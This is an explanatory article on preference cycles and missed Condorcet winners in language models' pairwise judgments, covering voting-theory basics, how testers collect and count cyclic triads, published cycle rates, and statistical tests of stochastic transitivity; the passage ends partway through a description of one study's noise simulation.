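# Preference Cycles and Missed Condorcet Winners in Language Models' Pairwise Judgments

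## What preference cycles and Condorcet winners are

A preference cycle occurs when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A Condorcet winner is the option that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. Both ideas belong to voting theory, and the second is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who studied such votes in 1785. They matter for language models because people now ask these models to make comparisons, such as which of two answers is better or which restaurant would suit a group whose members disagree.

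### Pairwise judgments and cycles

A pairwise judgment is a choice between two options shown together. Comparing every pair among n options takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, or 1,225 for fifty options. Choices are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. If someone chooses in every pair and the choices are transitive, the options form a single ranking, and each can be given a number so that the option with the higher number wins every comparison. This is impossible if the choices contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

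The smallest cycle is the cyclic triad, which involves three options, and researchers usually measure how often cycles occur by counting these triads. The three pairwise comparisons among A, B and C can come out in eight ways. Six correspond to the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, give an example from gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which a runaway car must hit one of two people or groups. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No ranking of the three is consistent with all these choices. When Chawla and colleagues write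 that a model "prefers" something, they mean only that it behaves as if it had that preference, and they make no claim about what happens inside it.

### Ballots and the Condorcet winner

When a group makes a decision, each member submits a ballot that ranks or rates the options. The full set of ballots is called the preference profile. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, assumes that every ballot is a complete ranking without ties, which keeps the definitions simple. Ratings also work because they imply a ranking. For example, someone who gives B four points, A two and C one has in effect ranked them B, A, C.

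To find out whether a group prefers x to y, one counts the ballots that place x above y and those that place y above x. The Condorcet winner is the option that comes out ahead in every such count. Foley and Maskin (2025), a legal scholar and an economist, illustrate it with three candidates called Red, Purple and Blue:

- 45% of voters rank Red first, Purple second and Blue third;
- 25% rank Purple first, Red second and Blue third;
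- 30% rank Blue first, Purple second and Red third.

Purple beats Red by 55% to 45% and Blue by 70% to 30%, so it is the Condorcet winner, even though the fewest voters rank it first. A rule or decider is Condorcet-consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Counting only first choices is not Condorcet-consistent, because it would elect Red here.

There isn't always a Condorcet winner, because of Condorcet's paradox. Suppose voter 1 ranks three options A > B > C, voter 2 ranks them B > C > A, and voter 3 ranks them C > A > B.

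| Pair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter's ranking is transitive. Suppose three voters rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This can happen because a different pair of voters forms each majority. There is no Condorcet winner here, since each option loses to one of the others. The groups holding each ranking need not be equal in size. If 35%, 34% and 31% of a large electorate hold these rankings, in that order, the majorities are 66%, 69% and 65%, and the cycle remains.

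A Condorcet winner can exist even when other options form a majority cycle. If a fourth option, D, is added and all three voters rank it first, D beats every other option, while A, B and C still form a cycle.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model answers "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The meaning of this cycle depends on what the model was judging.

The model may have judged by its own standards, without any voters' ballots to consider, as in the Moral Machine dilemmas. A cycle then means that no ranking describes the model's choices. Cycles can also occur in the choices of an LLM judge, a language model asked which of two texts or answers is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines them in triplets of models that respond to the same instruction. Some researchers also use the term "Condorcet winner" when there are no voters.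 In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models chose repeatedly between patient profiles, and the same profile beat all others in the choices of nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The model's repeated answers are treated as ballots here, so the finding does not show how well a model serves a group of people.

Alternatively, the model may have judged on behalf of a group whose majority preferences are cyclic. If a model is given the three ballots in the table and asked which option the group prefers in each pair, the correct answers form a cycle. Answers that fit a single ranking would get at least one pair wrong, so a test that penalised every cycle would penalise correct answers.

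In the remaining case, the ballots have a Condorcet winner but the model picks another option, such as Red in Foley and Maskin's example. This fault can occur in a single answer, without any cycle.

A model can cycle without missing a Condorcet winner. Suppose seven people's ballots make restaurant D the Condorcet winner, with A, B and C behind it in that order. The model picks D over each of the others, but it also picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The ballots contain no cycle, so this one comes from the model. When asked for one recommendation, the model still names D, which a majority prefers to each of the other restaurants.

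A model can also miss the Condorcet winner without any cycle in its judgments, if it follows a different rule. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, describe an electorate in which 60% rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner because 60% prefer it to each rival. The Borda count, a rule that awards points by rank, elects B. With two points for a first place and one for a second, it gives B 140 points, A 120 and C 40 for every hundred voters. A model that decided each pair by these totals would put B over A, A over C and B over C, which is not a cycle, but 60% of the voters would prefer A to its choice.

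Ties can also leave a profile with neither a cycle nor a Condorcet winner. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked models to choose for two people who had each rated five options. In one case the ratings were 1 and 9 for option C and 4 and 4 for option D, so one person preferred C and the other preferred D. Left to decide how to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose C, which has the larger sum, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D, which gives neither person a very low rating. Neither model passed over a Condorcet winner, since the profile had none.

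### How often real majorities are cyclic

It is easy to construct an example of a majority cycle. If three voters each pick one of the six rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 equally likely profiles are cyclic, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the share approaches 8.8%.

Cycles are rare in surveys of real voters, whose preferences are not random. Barbaro and Kurella examined surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential, in which respondents rated the parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and counted every pairwise majority. One election, the Peruvian presidential contest of 2011, lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle, and even that exception is doubtful. The cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for groups that the survey under-represented, and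 it did not return in any of 10,000 random resamplings of the weighted data. Across all the elections, they found cyclic majorities in 5 of the 8,099 possible sets of three options.

They favour the explanation that voters broadly agree on how the parties line up, even when they disagree about which is best. If parties are ordered from left to right, few people rank the middle one last, and a cycle needs a good number of people who do. Among 938 respondents in a survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centre-left party D66 led the conservative VVD by only 15, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by only 8. A cycle would have formed if both of these majorities had flipped, but only people who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third supported both changes, and just 50 respondents did so. A cycle would also have formed if GroenLinks had overtaken D66 while the two narrow majorities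 stayed as they were.

Counts of actual ranked ballots support the same conclusion for public elections. *BallotRank* (2026), a paper that proposes a new voting rule, reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. In its third collection, 22,309 polls from a free website where anyone can put a question to a group, only 73.62% had a Condorcet winner. The polls that had one averaged 33 ballots. Ties are more likely in small groups, so cycles don't necessarily account for the whole gap. A club choosing a film may also have no equivalent of left and right.

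If a model has read ballots from a real election and its judgments form a cycle, the ballots are very unlikely to be the cause, so a tester can reasonably start by presuming that something else is. That presumption is much weaker when the ballots come from a handful of friends or were generated at random. In either case, the tester can check whether the ballots explain the cycle by counting the majorities, which takes little effort.

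### Why the two faults matter

When preferences form a cycle, the order of comparisons can decide the outcome. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If two options are compared first and the winner then meets the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result, and if nobody sets it deliberately, the result depends on how the options happen to be listed. The user who receives the final answer will usually see no sign of this.

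Missing a Condorcet winner does more direct harm, because more of the people affected prefer that winner to the chosen option than the reverse. They could confirm this with one show of hands. Some voting theorists would still defend the choice, because a minority's strong feelings may deserve weight. That defence is harder to make when nobody told the model which rule to follow than when somebody adopted the rule on purpose.

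### Noise, presentation or stable behaviour

A tester cannot tell from a single round of answers why a model cycled or missed the Condorcet winner. The three candidate causes would lead to different results when the tester asks the questions again, either word for word or in changed form.

The first is sampling noise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. On this hypothesis, the model has one ranking and departs from it only by random error. If so, cycles should appear and disappear as the tester repeats the questions, and the more frequent answers to each pair should gradually form a ranking. Rewording a question should change answers no more often than repeating it does. The model should miss a Condorcet winner only occasionally.

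A cycle can also come from the order in which the options are presented. A model that always picks the first option it sees will answer "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" with A, B and C, which form a cycle even though the model has no preference among the options. Repeating the questions word for word reproduces the cycle every time, so it can look like a firm preference. Swapping the two options in each question reverses the cycle, which shows that it came from the order.

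Stable behaviour should persist when questions are repeated or reworded. The model may follow a rule such as Borda's and keep choosing the same wrong option, or it may judge each pair by a different standard and so cycle consistently. Its answers may also vary from one to the next and still be stable in the long run. Suppose the model draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random for each question. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which reproduces Condorcet's table with draws in place of voters. Changing answers therefore don't prove that the choices are noise, and the relevant test is whether their frequencies settle into a ranking.

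Chawla and colleagues tested seven downloadable models with both kinds of repetition, using four wordings and both orders of every pair. They found that even within one fixed wording and order, every model on every task was more inconsistent than a single ranking with noise allows. However, their measure covers more than cycles. It also counts a model as inconsistent if it chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 60% of the time, even though those choices fit one ranking.

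Du's experiment shows why a tester needs to repeat the original prompt as well as reword it. On 250 profiles, moving the same ratings from an abstract question to one about restaurants changed GPT-5.6 Sol's choice in 15.2% of cases, while repeating the abstract question changed it in 8.0%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 20.0% and 20.4%. Without the repeat, a tester would have attributed Claude Sonnet 5's changes to the restaurant setting, even though its choice changed about as often when the prompt stayed the same.

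## Collecting pairwise judgments and counting the cycles

A tester needs to know how often a model's cycles occur before looking for their cause. The measured rate depends heavily on how the tester collects the judgments, because each decision about collection can hide cycles or create them.

### Which pairs to ask

With a small set of options, the simplest plan is to ask about every pair. Eight options make 28 pairs and 56 triads, while fifty make 19,600 triads. A triad is usable only if the model has judged all three of its pairs, so if a tester asks about a random tenth of the pairs, only about one triad in a thousand will be usable.

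When a set is very large, researchers have to choose which pairs to ask about. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, which make 124,750 pairs. They started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a score to each outcome. They then asked mainly about pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and few comparisons so far. This estimates scores efficiently, but answers vary most when options are close, so triads made of such pairs will probably contain more cycles than a random sample would. An optional last step fills in the unasked pairs from the fitted scores. These answers don't belong in a cycle count, because they follow the ranking given by the scores and so can't form a cycle among themselves.

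The tester also decides which option to list first. If every prompt lists the options alphabetically, a model that always picks the first one will produce a perfect ranking with no cycles. If the order is random, the same model's choices will look random. Testers usually guard against this by asking about each pair in both orders.

Asking the questions in one conversation can also change the answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, each model could see its earlier answers, as the human participants could. Without this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from prioritizing patients who drank little to prioritizing younger ones. A model that can see its earlier answers may also stay consistent with them, which would hide cycles that appear when each question is asked separately.

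### Whether to allow ties

Mazeika and colleagues allowed no ties and told the models to reply only "A" or "B". Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that models express indifference by always picking the same letter, and they averaged the two orders so that such pairs count as 50–50. Across many models, this averaging helped the fitted scores predict choices left out of the fitting. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the model has a weak bias towards one letter that only matters when the options are close. Either way, a forced answer to such a pair doesn't show which option the model prefers, and three such answers can form a cycle.

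Allowing ties avoids this problem, but the tester must then decide which combinations of ties and preferences are inconsistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a strict rule: if A beats B, and B beats or ties with C, then A must beat C. Suppose a judge rates three texts 10, 9 and 8 and declares a tie whenever two ratings differ by less than 1.5. The first text beats the third, and the third ties with the second, so the rule requires the first to beat the second. Those two tie, so the rule counts a violation even though the ratings form a ranking and the answers contain no cycle.

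The tie rule also changes the rate expected by chance. If a model picks "first", "second" or "tie" at random, three comparisons have 27 equally likely outcomes. Two of these (7%) are cycles, but 14 (52%) break the stricter rule.

### How many times to ask

Suppose a model ranks three options and picks the higher-ranked one in each pair 80% of the time, with each answer independent of the others. If the tester asks about each pair once, the three answers will form a cycle 16% of the time. In general, if the model picks the higher-ranked option with probability p, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p). In the 80% example, taking the majority of three answers for each pair lowers the cycle rate to 9.3%, and taking the majority of nine lowers it to 1.9%. Two studies could therefore report cycle rates of 16% and 2% for the same model because they asked about each pair a different number of times.

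Repeating the questions doesn't remove every cycle. If a model draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random for each question, as in the earlier example, its single answers form a cycle one time in three. Majorities over many repeats almost always form one, because the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three. More repeats can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of cycles.

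Recording only the majority answer also hides how large the majority was, since six answers out of ten and ten out of ten both count as a win. The raw counts are worth keeping because any later test for sampling noise will need them.

### How to read the answer

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 1, the model draws tokens according to their probabilities, so enough repeats will show a 60–40 preference for A. At temperature zero, it takes the most likely token, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same text. This requires fewer repeats, but a cycle made of three near-ties then looks the same as one made of three strong preferences. Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, so Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, still asked each question three times at that setting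 and took the majority answer.

High temperatures can create cycles by making choices nearly random. In the kidney study, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the most favoured patient profile in every comparison at temperatures 0 and 1. At temperature 2, it chose that profile half the time, and all eight profiles won between 46% and 53% of their comparisons, about what coin flips would produce.

The third method is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token of its answer. One request gives the choice probability for that prompt, and the tester can average it over both orders. This works less well when the model reasons before answering. The reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then, so the probability reflects that one line of reasoning and not the range of verdicts the model might reach. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts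 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation was 0.065 when the model answered directly and 0.002 when it explained itself first. Sampling the whole response several times is safer for a model that reasons.

Instead of asking the model to compare pairs, some testers ask it to score each option separately and then rank the options by score. A ranking by score can't contain a cycle, so a cycle rate of zero from this method shows nothing about how the model would judge the options side by side.

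### Counting cyclic triads

If the model has judged every pair and there are no ties, the tester can count cyclic triads without checking them one by one. It is enough to know how many other options each option beats, a number known as its Copeland score. For n options with scores s:

cyclic triads = C(n,3) − the sum of C(s,2) over all the options

Here C(n,3) is the number of ways to choose three options from n, and C(s,2) equals s(s − 1)/2. The formula works because every triad that isn't a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option that beats s others beats both other options in C(s,2) triads, so the sum is the number of transitive triads, and the rest are cycles.

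If five options have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, they form C(5,3) = 10 triads. An option with w wins beats both others in C(w,2) triads, so 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 triads are transitive and the other 3 are cyclic.

One set of judgments with these scores follows the ranking A, B, C, D, E in every pair except one, where the model picks E over A. That single answer causes all three cycles. A beats B, B beats E, and E beats A, and the same happens with C or D in place of B. If the model had reversed two neighbours in the ranking, such as B and C, the result would be a slightly different ranking with no cycles. The number of cycles is therefore a poor guide to the number of unusual answers.

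A useful baseline is the cycle rate for random answers, which averages a quarter because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triad are cycles. The five-option example exceeds that rate even though nine of its ten answers fit one ranking, so a small set can establish little. With fifty options, random answers would produce about 4,900 cyclic triads, close to the maximum of 5,200. A rate far below a quarter in such a large set is good evidence that the model's choices mostly follow an order.

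### Measured rates

Jahan and colleagues tested three models as judges of long answers to questions, using material from sources such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity in 4.7% of the triples tested, Llama-4-Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash's in 15.3%. The three models predicted which answer people preferred almost equally well, with accuracies between 68% and 69%, so one judge can produce cycles three times as often as another and still agree with people about as much. Swapping the two answers lowered Gemini's and Llama's accuracy by about two percentage points and barely changed GPT-4o's, which suggests that sensitivity to answer order explains some of the difference in cycles.

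Wang and colleagues compared several ways of reading a judge's output on MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from six models. They had the judge compare every pair of answers in both orders, with and without a short explanation before the verdict. In one method, they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two. In the other, they averaged the probabilities over both orders before choosing a verdict.

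| Judge | How they read the verdict | Violations with reasoning | Violations without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely verdict in each order | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | Averaged probabilities | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Most likely verdict in each order | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Averaged probabilities | 4.0% | 2.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the rate in every row, but the method of reading the verdict had a much larger effect, changing the rate almost tenfold for Llama without reasoning. Ties probably explain much of this difference. The first method records a tie when the most likely verdicts in the two orders disagree, while averaged probabilities almost never tie exactly. Under the strict rule, a triple that includes a tie can count as a violation without being a cycle.

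*Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested four small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, as film recommenders. The models violated transitivity 5% to 13% of the time. They did much worse on rules about choosing from larger sets. For example, a film chosen from a long list should still be chosen after other films are removed, but the models broke this rule 37% to 65% of the time. A model with a low cycle rate can therefore be very inconsistent when choosing among more than two options.

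### Why these rates cannot be ranked against each other

These figures measure different things, so Llama-4-Scout's rate of 12.2% doesn't show that it is about as inconsistent as the worst of the small film recommenders. Even for a single model, GPT-4o, the rate was 4.7% in the long-answer study and between 0.3% and 2.6% on MT-Bench. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a third collection of answers, with averaged probabilities and a five-point scale in place of a two-way choice, the rate was 2.0%, more than six times the 0.3% they obtained on MT-Bench with the same averaging and no reasoning.

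The studies also differ in which triples they count. Jahan and colleagues exclude as untestable any triple in which B won against both A and C, because those results don't imply a preference between A and C. If answers were coin flips, excluding these triples would raise the expected share of cycles from a quarter to a third, and also excluding those in which B loses to both would raise it to a half. The strict tie rule gives yet another chance level.

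The choice of items can decide the result even when the rules are identical. If a model picks the better of two options 99% of the time because they are far apart, single answers will produce cycles in about 1% of triads. If the options are so close that it picks the better one only 60% of the time, the rate will be 24%. The kidney study's eight profiles combine two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient is at least as well placed on all three, so only nine pairs require a trade-off, which leaves little room for cycles.

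Cycle rates are comparable when the models judge the same items under the same rules, as they do within each of these studies. A published rate is much more useful if it comes with the number of triads, the tie rule and the rate that random answers would produce.

### Whether stronger models cycle less

The best-known evidence that larger models' pairwise preferences rarely form cycles comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 23 models released by the end of 2024. They asked each question ten times at temperature 1, in both orders, then sampled triads from the results to check for cycles. The probability of a cycle fell steeply as scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose, and was below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that coherent values emerge as models grow.

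The fall in cycles may also reflect the larger models' more decisive answers. If a model goes from picking its higher-ranked option 80% of the time to 99%, the cycle rate for single answers drops from 16% to 1% without any change in the ranking. Many of the 500 outcomes are also so different, such as a kayak and a global disaster, that a model can choose between them without finely ordered values.

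Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test of the claim in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote better and worse versions of each to make seven-step ladders. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. A slide presentation of the same title from MINT, Ajayi and Chowdhury's laboratory, reports that models ordered pairs from the same ladder correctly 97.3% of the time. The researchers then had models choose between each step and a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator's life. A model should choose the happiness at least as often when there is more of it. On average, the models' choices met this condition in only 59.5% of cases.

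A comparison can be among the 40% that failed without containing a cycle. If a model picks one step over the alligator in 19 of 20 trials and the next step in 17, it fails the test even though it prefers both steps to the alligator. Chance can also produce failures, since a model that is evenly split at two neighbouring steps will show a drop about 44% of the time with 20 trials of each. Still, the test focuses on the kind of comparison that a varied set of outcomes mostly leaves out, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of coherence may have been too strong.

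Their results also weaken the link with size. The slides list several models twice without labelling the settings, so some have two scores here. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, with 80.1% and 76.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and 41.3%, below the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini at 74.3% and 54.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%. Training after the initial stage seems to matter more, since GLM-4.5's base version scored 10.1% and its finished version scored at least 70.7%.

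Ajayi and colleagues found that models were more coherent when given time to reason, whereas Wang and colleagues found that reasoning raised the violation rate. These findings needn't conflict, because the studies used different measures and different kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues asked two 2024 models for a brief explanation, while Ajayi and colleagues, in the newer study, turned on a reasoning mode built into some of their models. Capability and reasoning may well reduce cycles, but a tester can't assume that a strong model has none. In the long-answer study, Gemini-2.5-flash cycled more than the older GPT-4o.

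A model with a low cycle rate can also be inconsistent in other ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for numbers, such as how much a person would pay for an item. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. They found that no single set of values could faithfully reproduce the answers.

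### A clear winner despite cycles

For many purposes only the top choice matters, and cycles further down do not affect it. In the kidney study, the profile of a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won every contest. The researchers report no cycle count, but the formula gives the maximum possible with such a result. An option that beats the other seven can't be part of any cycle. The other seven form 35 triads, of which at most 14 can be cyclic. That is a quarter of all 56 triads, so a model could produce as many cycles as coin flips would on average and still have one option that beats all the others.

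The middle of the ranking is less certain. The researchers ranked the profiles both by their share of comparisons won and by the Kemeny-Young rule, which finds the ranking that conflicts least with the pairwise choices. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first method ranked a healthy young patient who drank heavily above an old patient who rarely drank and had a history of cancer, and the second reversed their order. This doesn't prove that the model's choices contained a cycle, since the two methods can disagree even without one.

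The winning profile was also an easy case, because it was at least as good as every other on age, drinking and health. When options involve trade-offs, a tester has to check whether any option beats all the others. The tester can use the Copeland scores from the cycle count for this, since an option that beats all the others has a score of n − 1.

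## Testing whether sampling noise explains the cycles

A model with one fixed ranking can still produce cycles if its answers are partly random. If it follows its ranking on each pair independently with probability p, one round of three questions is cyclic with probability p(1 − p). This is 24% when p is 0.6 and 9% when p is 0.9.

### How far repetition removes the noise

The number of repeats needed to remove these cycles depends on how close the options are. If the model follows its ranking 90% of the time, taking the majority of five answers per pair is enough to keep noise-produced cycles below 1% of triads. If it follows its ranking only 60% of the time, reaching that threshold takes about 130 answers per pair. Nine answers per pair would lower the cycle rate only from 24% to 20% in that case.

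A real set of options contains both easy and close pairs, so a fixed number of repeats per pair wastes repeats on the easy ones and leaves the close ones unsettled. It makes sense to collect a few answers for every pair first, then more for the pairs whose answers split nearly evenly.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all sampling noise, but it also turns near-ties into fixed choices. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 51% of the time. A tester would need thousands of answers to distinguish this from coin flips. At temperature zero the same model produces the cycle every time, although a trivial change to the prompt might reverse any of the three answers.

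Real models do behave this consistently. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred and repeated a sample of the questions ten times at temperature zero. Depending on the model, an average of 95.9% to 100% of answers matched the model's most common answer to the same question. Three models never changed an answer in 400 calls. The changes were concentrated among films with similar scores, where near-ties are most likely.

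Repeats at a higher temperature are more informative. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a page of software documentation, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini chose between actions such as escalating a support ticket or sending an automatic reply. At temperature 0.7, the model gave mixed answers over 20 repeats for only 8% to 12% of the sets of options. If a model gives the same answer all 20 times, its probability of choosing that answer at that setting is very likely above 86%, so sampling noise is a poor explanation for a cycle made of three such pairs. The documentation concludes that the model's inconsistency is "structural, not noise", but its tests also include choices among three actions, so many of the contradictions it found may not be pairwise cycles.

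### What one ranking with noise predicts

Testing the noise explanation requires knowing what pattern of choice probabilities it allows. Two standard models specify this pattern, and both give each option a fixed score.

In the Thurstone model, the chooser adds a random amount from a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each option's score and picks the option with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different distribution. If A and B have positive strengths a and b, the probability of choosing A is a/(a + b). With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the chooser picks A over B 67% of the time, B over C 67% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time.

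It is no accident that the last figure is the highest. Write u(A) for A's score, and suppose that the noise for each option is independent and comes from the same distribution. The chooser picks A over B when the noise doesn't overturn the gap between their scores, so

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

where F is the same function for every pair. F never falls as the gap grows, and it equals one half when the gap is zero. If the model usually chooses A over B and B over C, neither of those gaps is negative. The gap between A and C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either one. The model must therefore choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. This condition is strong stochastic transitivity, and every model of this type satisfies it, whatever the shape of the noise.

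Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if the model chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. The more probable choices then fit one ranking, possibly with ties, and their exact frequencies don't matter.

| Pattern | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak condition | Strong condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with strengths 4, 2, 1 | 67% | 67% | 80% | Holds | Holds |
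| One ranking, uneven frequencies | 80% | 70% | 60% | Holds | Fails |
| Stable cycle | 65% | 65% | 45% | Fails | Fails |

In the second row, the model usually prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so its usual choices contain no cycle. But it prefers A to C only 60% of the time. If it had a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise, that rate would be at least 80%.

Jee and Shaw also estimated how many cycles noise would cause by fitting Bradley-Terry strengths to each model's film choices and simulating answers from them. Depending on the model, cycles appeared in 16.1% to 19.9% of triads in the simulations and 3.8% to 12.7% in the real answers, so the models cycled less than a noisy ranking would. The comparison probably overstates the noise, because the models answered at temperature zero. If a model always picks one film against the overall ranking, the fit treats that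 as random error, and the simulation then scatters similar errors across other pairs. Still, the number of cycles in this study gives no reason to reject a single ranking.

### Testing the weak condition

Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A in most of its repeated answers. If its true choice probabilities satisfy the weak condition, at least one of these three choices has a probability of no more than one half (leaving aside exact ties). Such a choice has at most a 2.1% chance of winning 15 or more times out of 20, but up to a 5.8% chance of winning 14 or more. With 20 answers per pair, a tester therefore needs at least 15 wins in all three pairs to reject the condition at the usual 5% level. Someone searching through thousands of triads needs a stricter threshold, because a few would otherwise pass by luck.

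This standard is hard to meet with few answers per pair, even when the cycle is real. The model in the earlier example draws one of three rankings at random and makes each choice in the cycle two thirds of the time. It would meet the standard in all three pairs less than 3% of the time with 20 answers per pair, and almost 90% of the time with 100.

Finding no violation doesn't show that the weak condition holds. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual procedure by assuming that the condition fails and looking for evidence against that assumption. For each triad, the test measures how strongly the answers contradict each of the two possible cycles. It confirms the condition at the 5% level if the smallest of these values across all triads exceeds about 4.23.

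For a model that ranks A, B, C, the only evidence against the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is how often it picks A over C. If the model picks the higher-ranked option in 60 of 100 answers for every pair, the test result is 4.03, just below the threshold. With 66 of 110, it is 4.43, which is above the threshold. In Toyoda's simulations, which used 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, the test was generally more successful with more comparisons and stronger preferences. A study with 20 answers per pair can rarely confirm the condition for close options.

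In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) ran an early test of this kind on ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They took five sets of five gambles from experiments on human transitivity. In one set, the gambles range from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, so each step gives up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning. The researchers presented the amounts and probabilities in six formats. Each model answered every pair within a set 20 times per format, with ten random seeds in each of the two orders.

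They found only one clear violation of the weak condition in 300 tests. Another 300 tests checked whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, and they found ten violations. All 11 violations were in versions tuned for chat or instructions, and seven were in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

With only twenty answers per pair, this is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem. Song and colleagues compared the probability of the weak condition before and after seeing the data, and counted a violation if it fell to less than about a third of its starting value. For five options, only 12% of possible choice probabilities satisfy the condition, so its probability had to fall from 12% to below roughly 4% to count as a violation. If a model made each choice in a cycle 14 times out of 20, there would still be about an 11% chance that the cycle wasn't real, so the test could miss it.

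The study also combined the results from both presentation orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble would choose each option ten times out of 20. An even split in every pair violates neither condition. The study suggests that strong, stable cycles were rare, but a model could pass without comparing the gambles.

### Testing the strong condition

Chawla and colleagues tested the stricter prediction on seven models and four tasks. Each task had 50 items, which form 19,600 triads. Two tasks had correct answers. One asked which of two American cities has more people, and the other asked which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. In the remaining two tasks, the models judged Moral Machine dilemmas and picked the funnier of two jokes. The models were DeepSeek-R1 14B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

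For each task, they wrote two phrasings of the question, each with and without a role such as professional comedian. They used each of these four prompts with the items in both orders, which gives eight conditions. Within each condition, they asked every question several times at the model's default temperature.

Chawla and colleagues first ordered the items by Borda score, which here means an item's average share of wins against all the others. For three items A, B and C in that order, the strong condition requires the model to choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B, and at least as often as it chooses B over C. The deficit is how far the rate for A over C falls below the higher of the other two rates, or zero if it doesn't. They then averaged the deficit over all triads. The second and third patterns in the table above both have a deficit of 20 percentage points, although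 only the third is a cycle.

Sampling noise produces some deficit even if the strong condition is true, because observed frequencies never match the true probabilities exactly. To estimate how much to expect, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the probability of choosing one item over another from the gap between their Borda scores. They required the curve to equal one half at a gap of zero and never to fall as the gap grows, but otherwise fitted its shape freely to the data. Probabilities from such a curve always satisfy the strong condition. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from these probabilities and checked how often the simulated deficit was at least as large as the real one.

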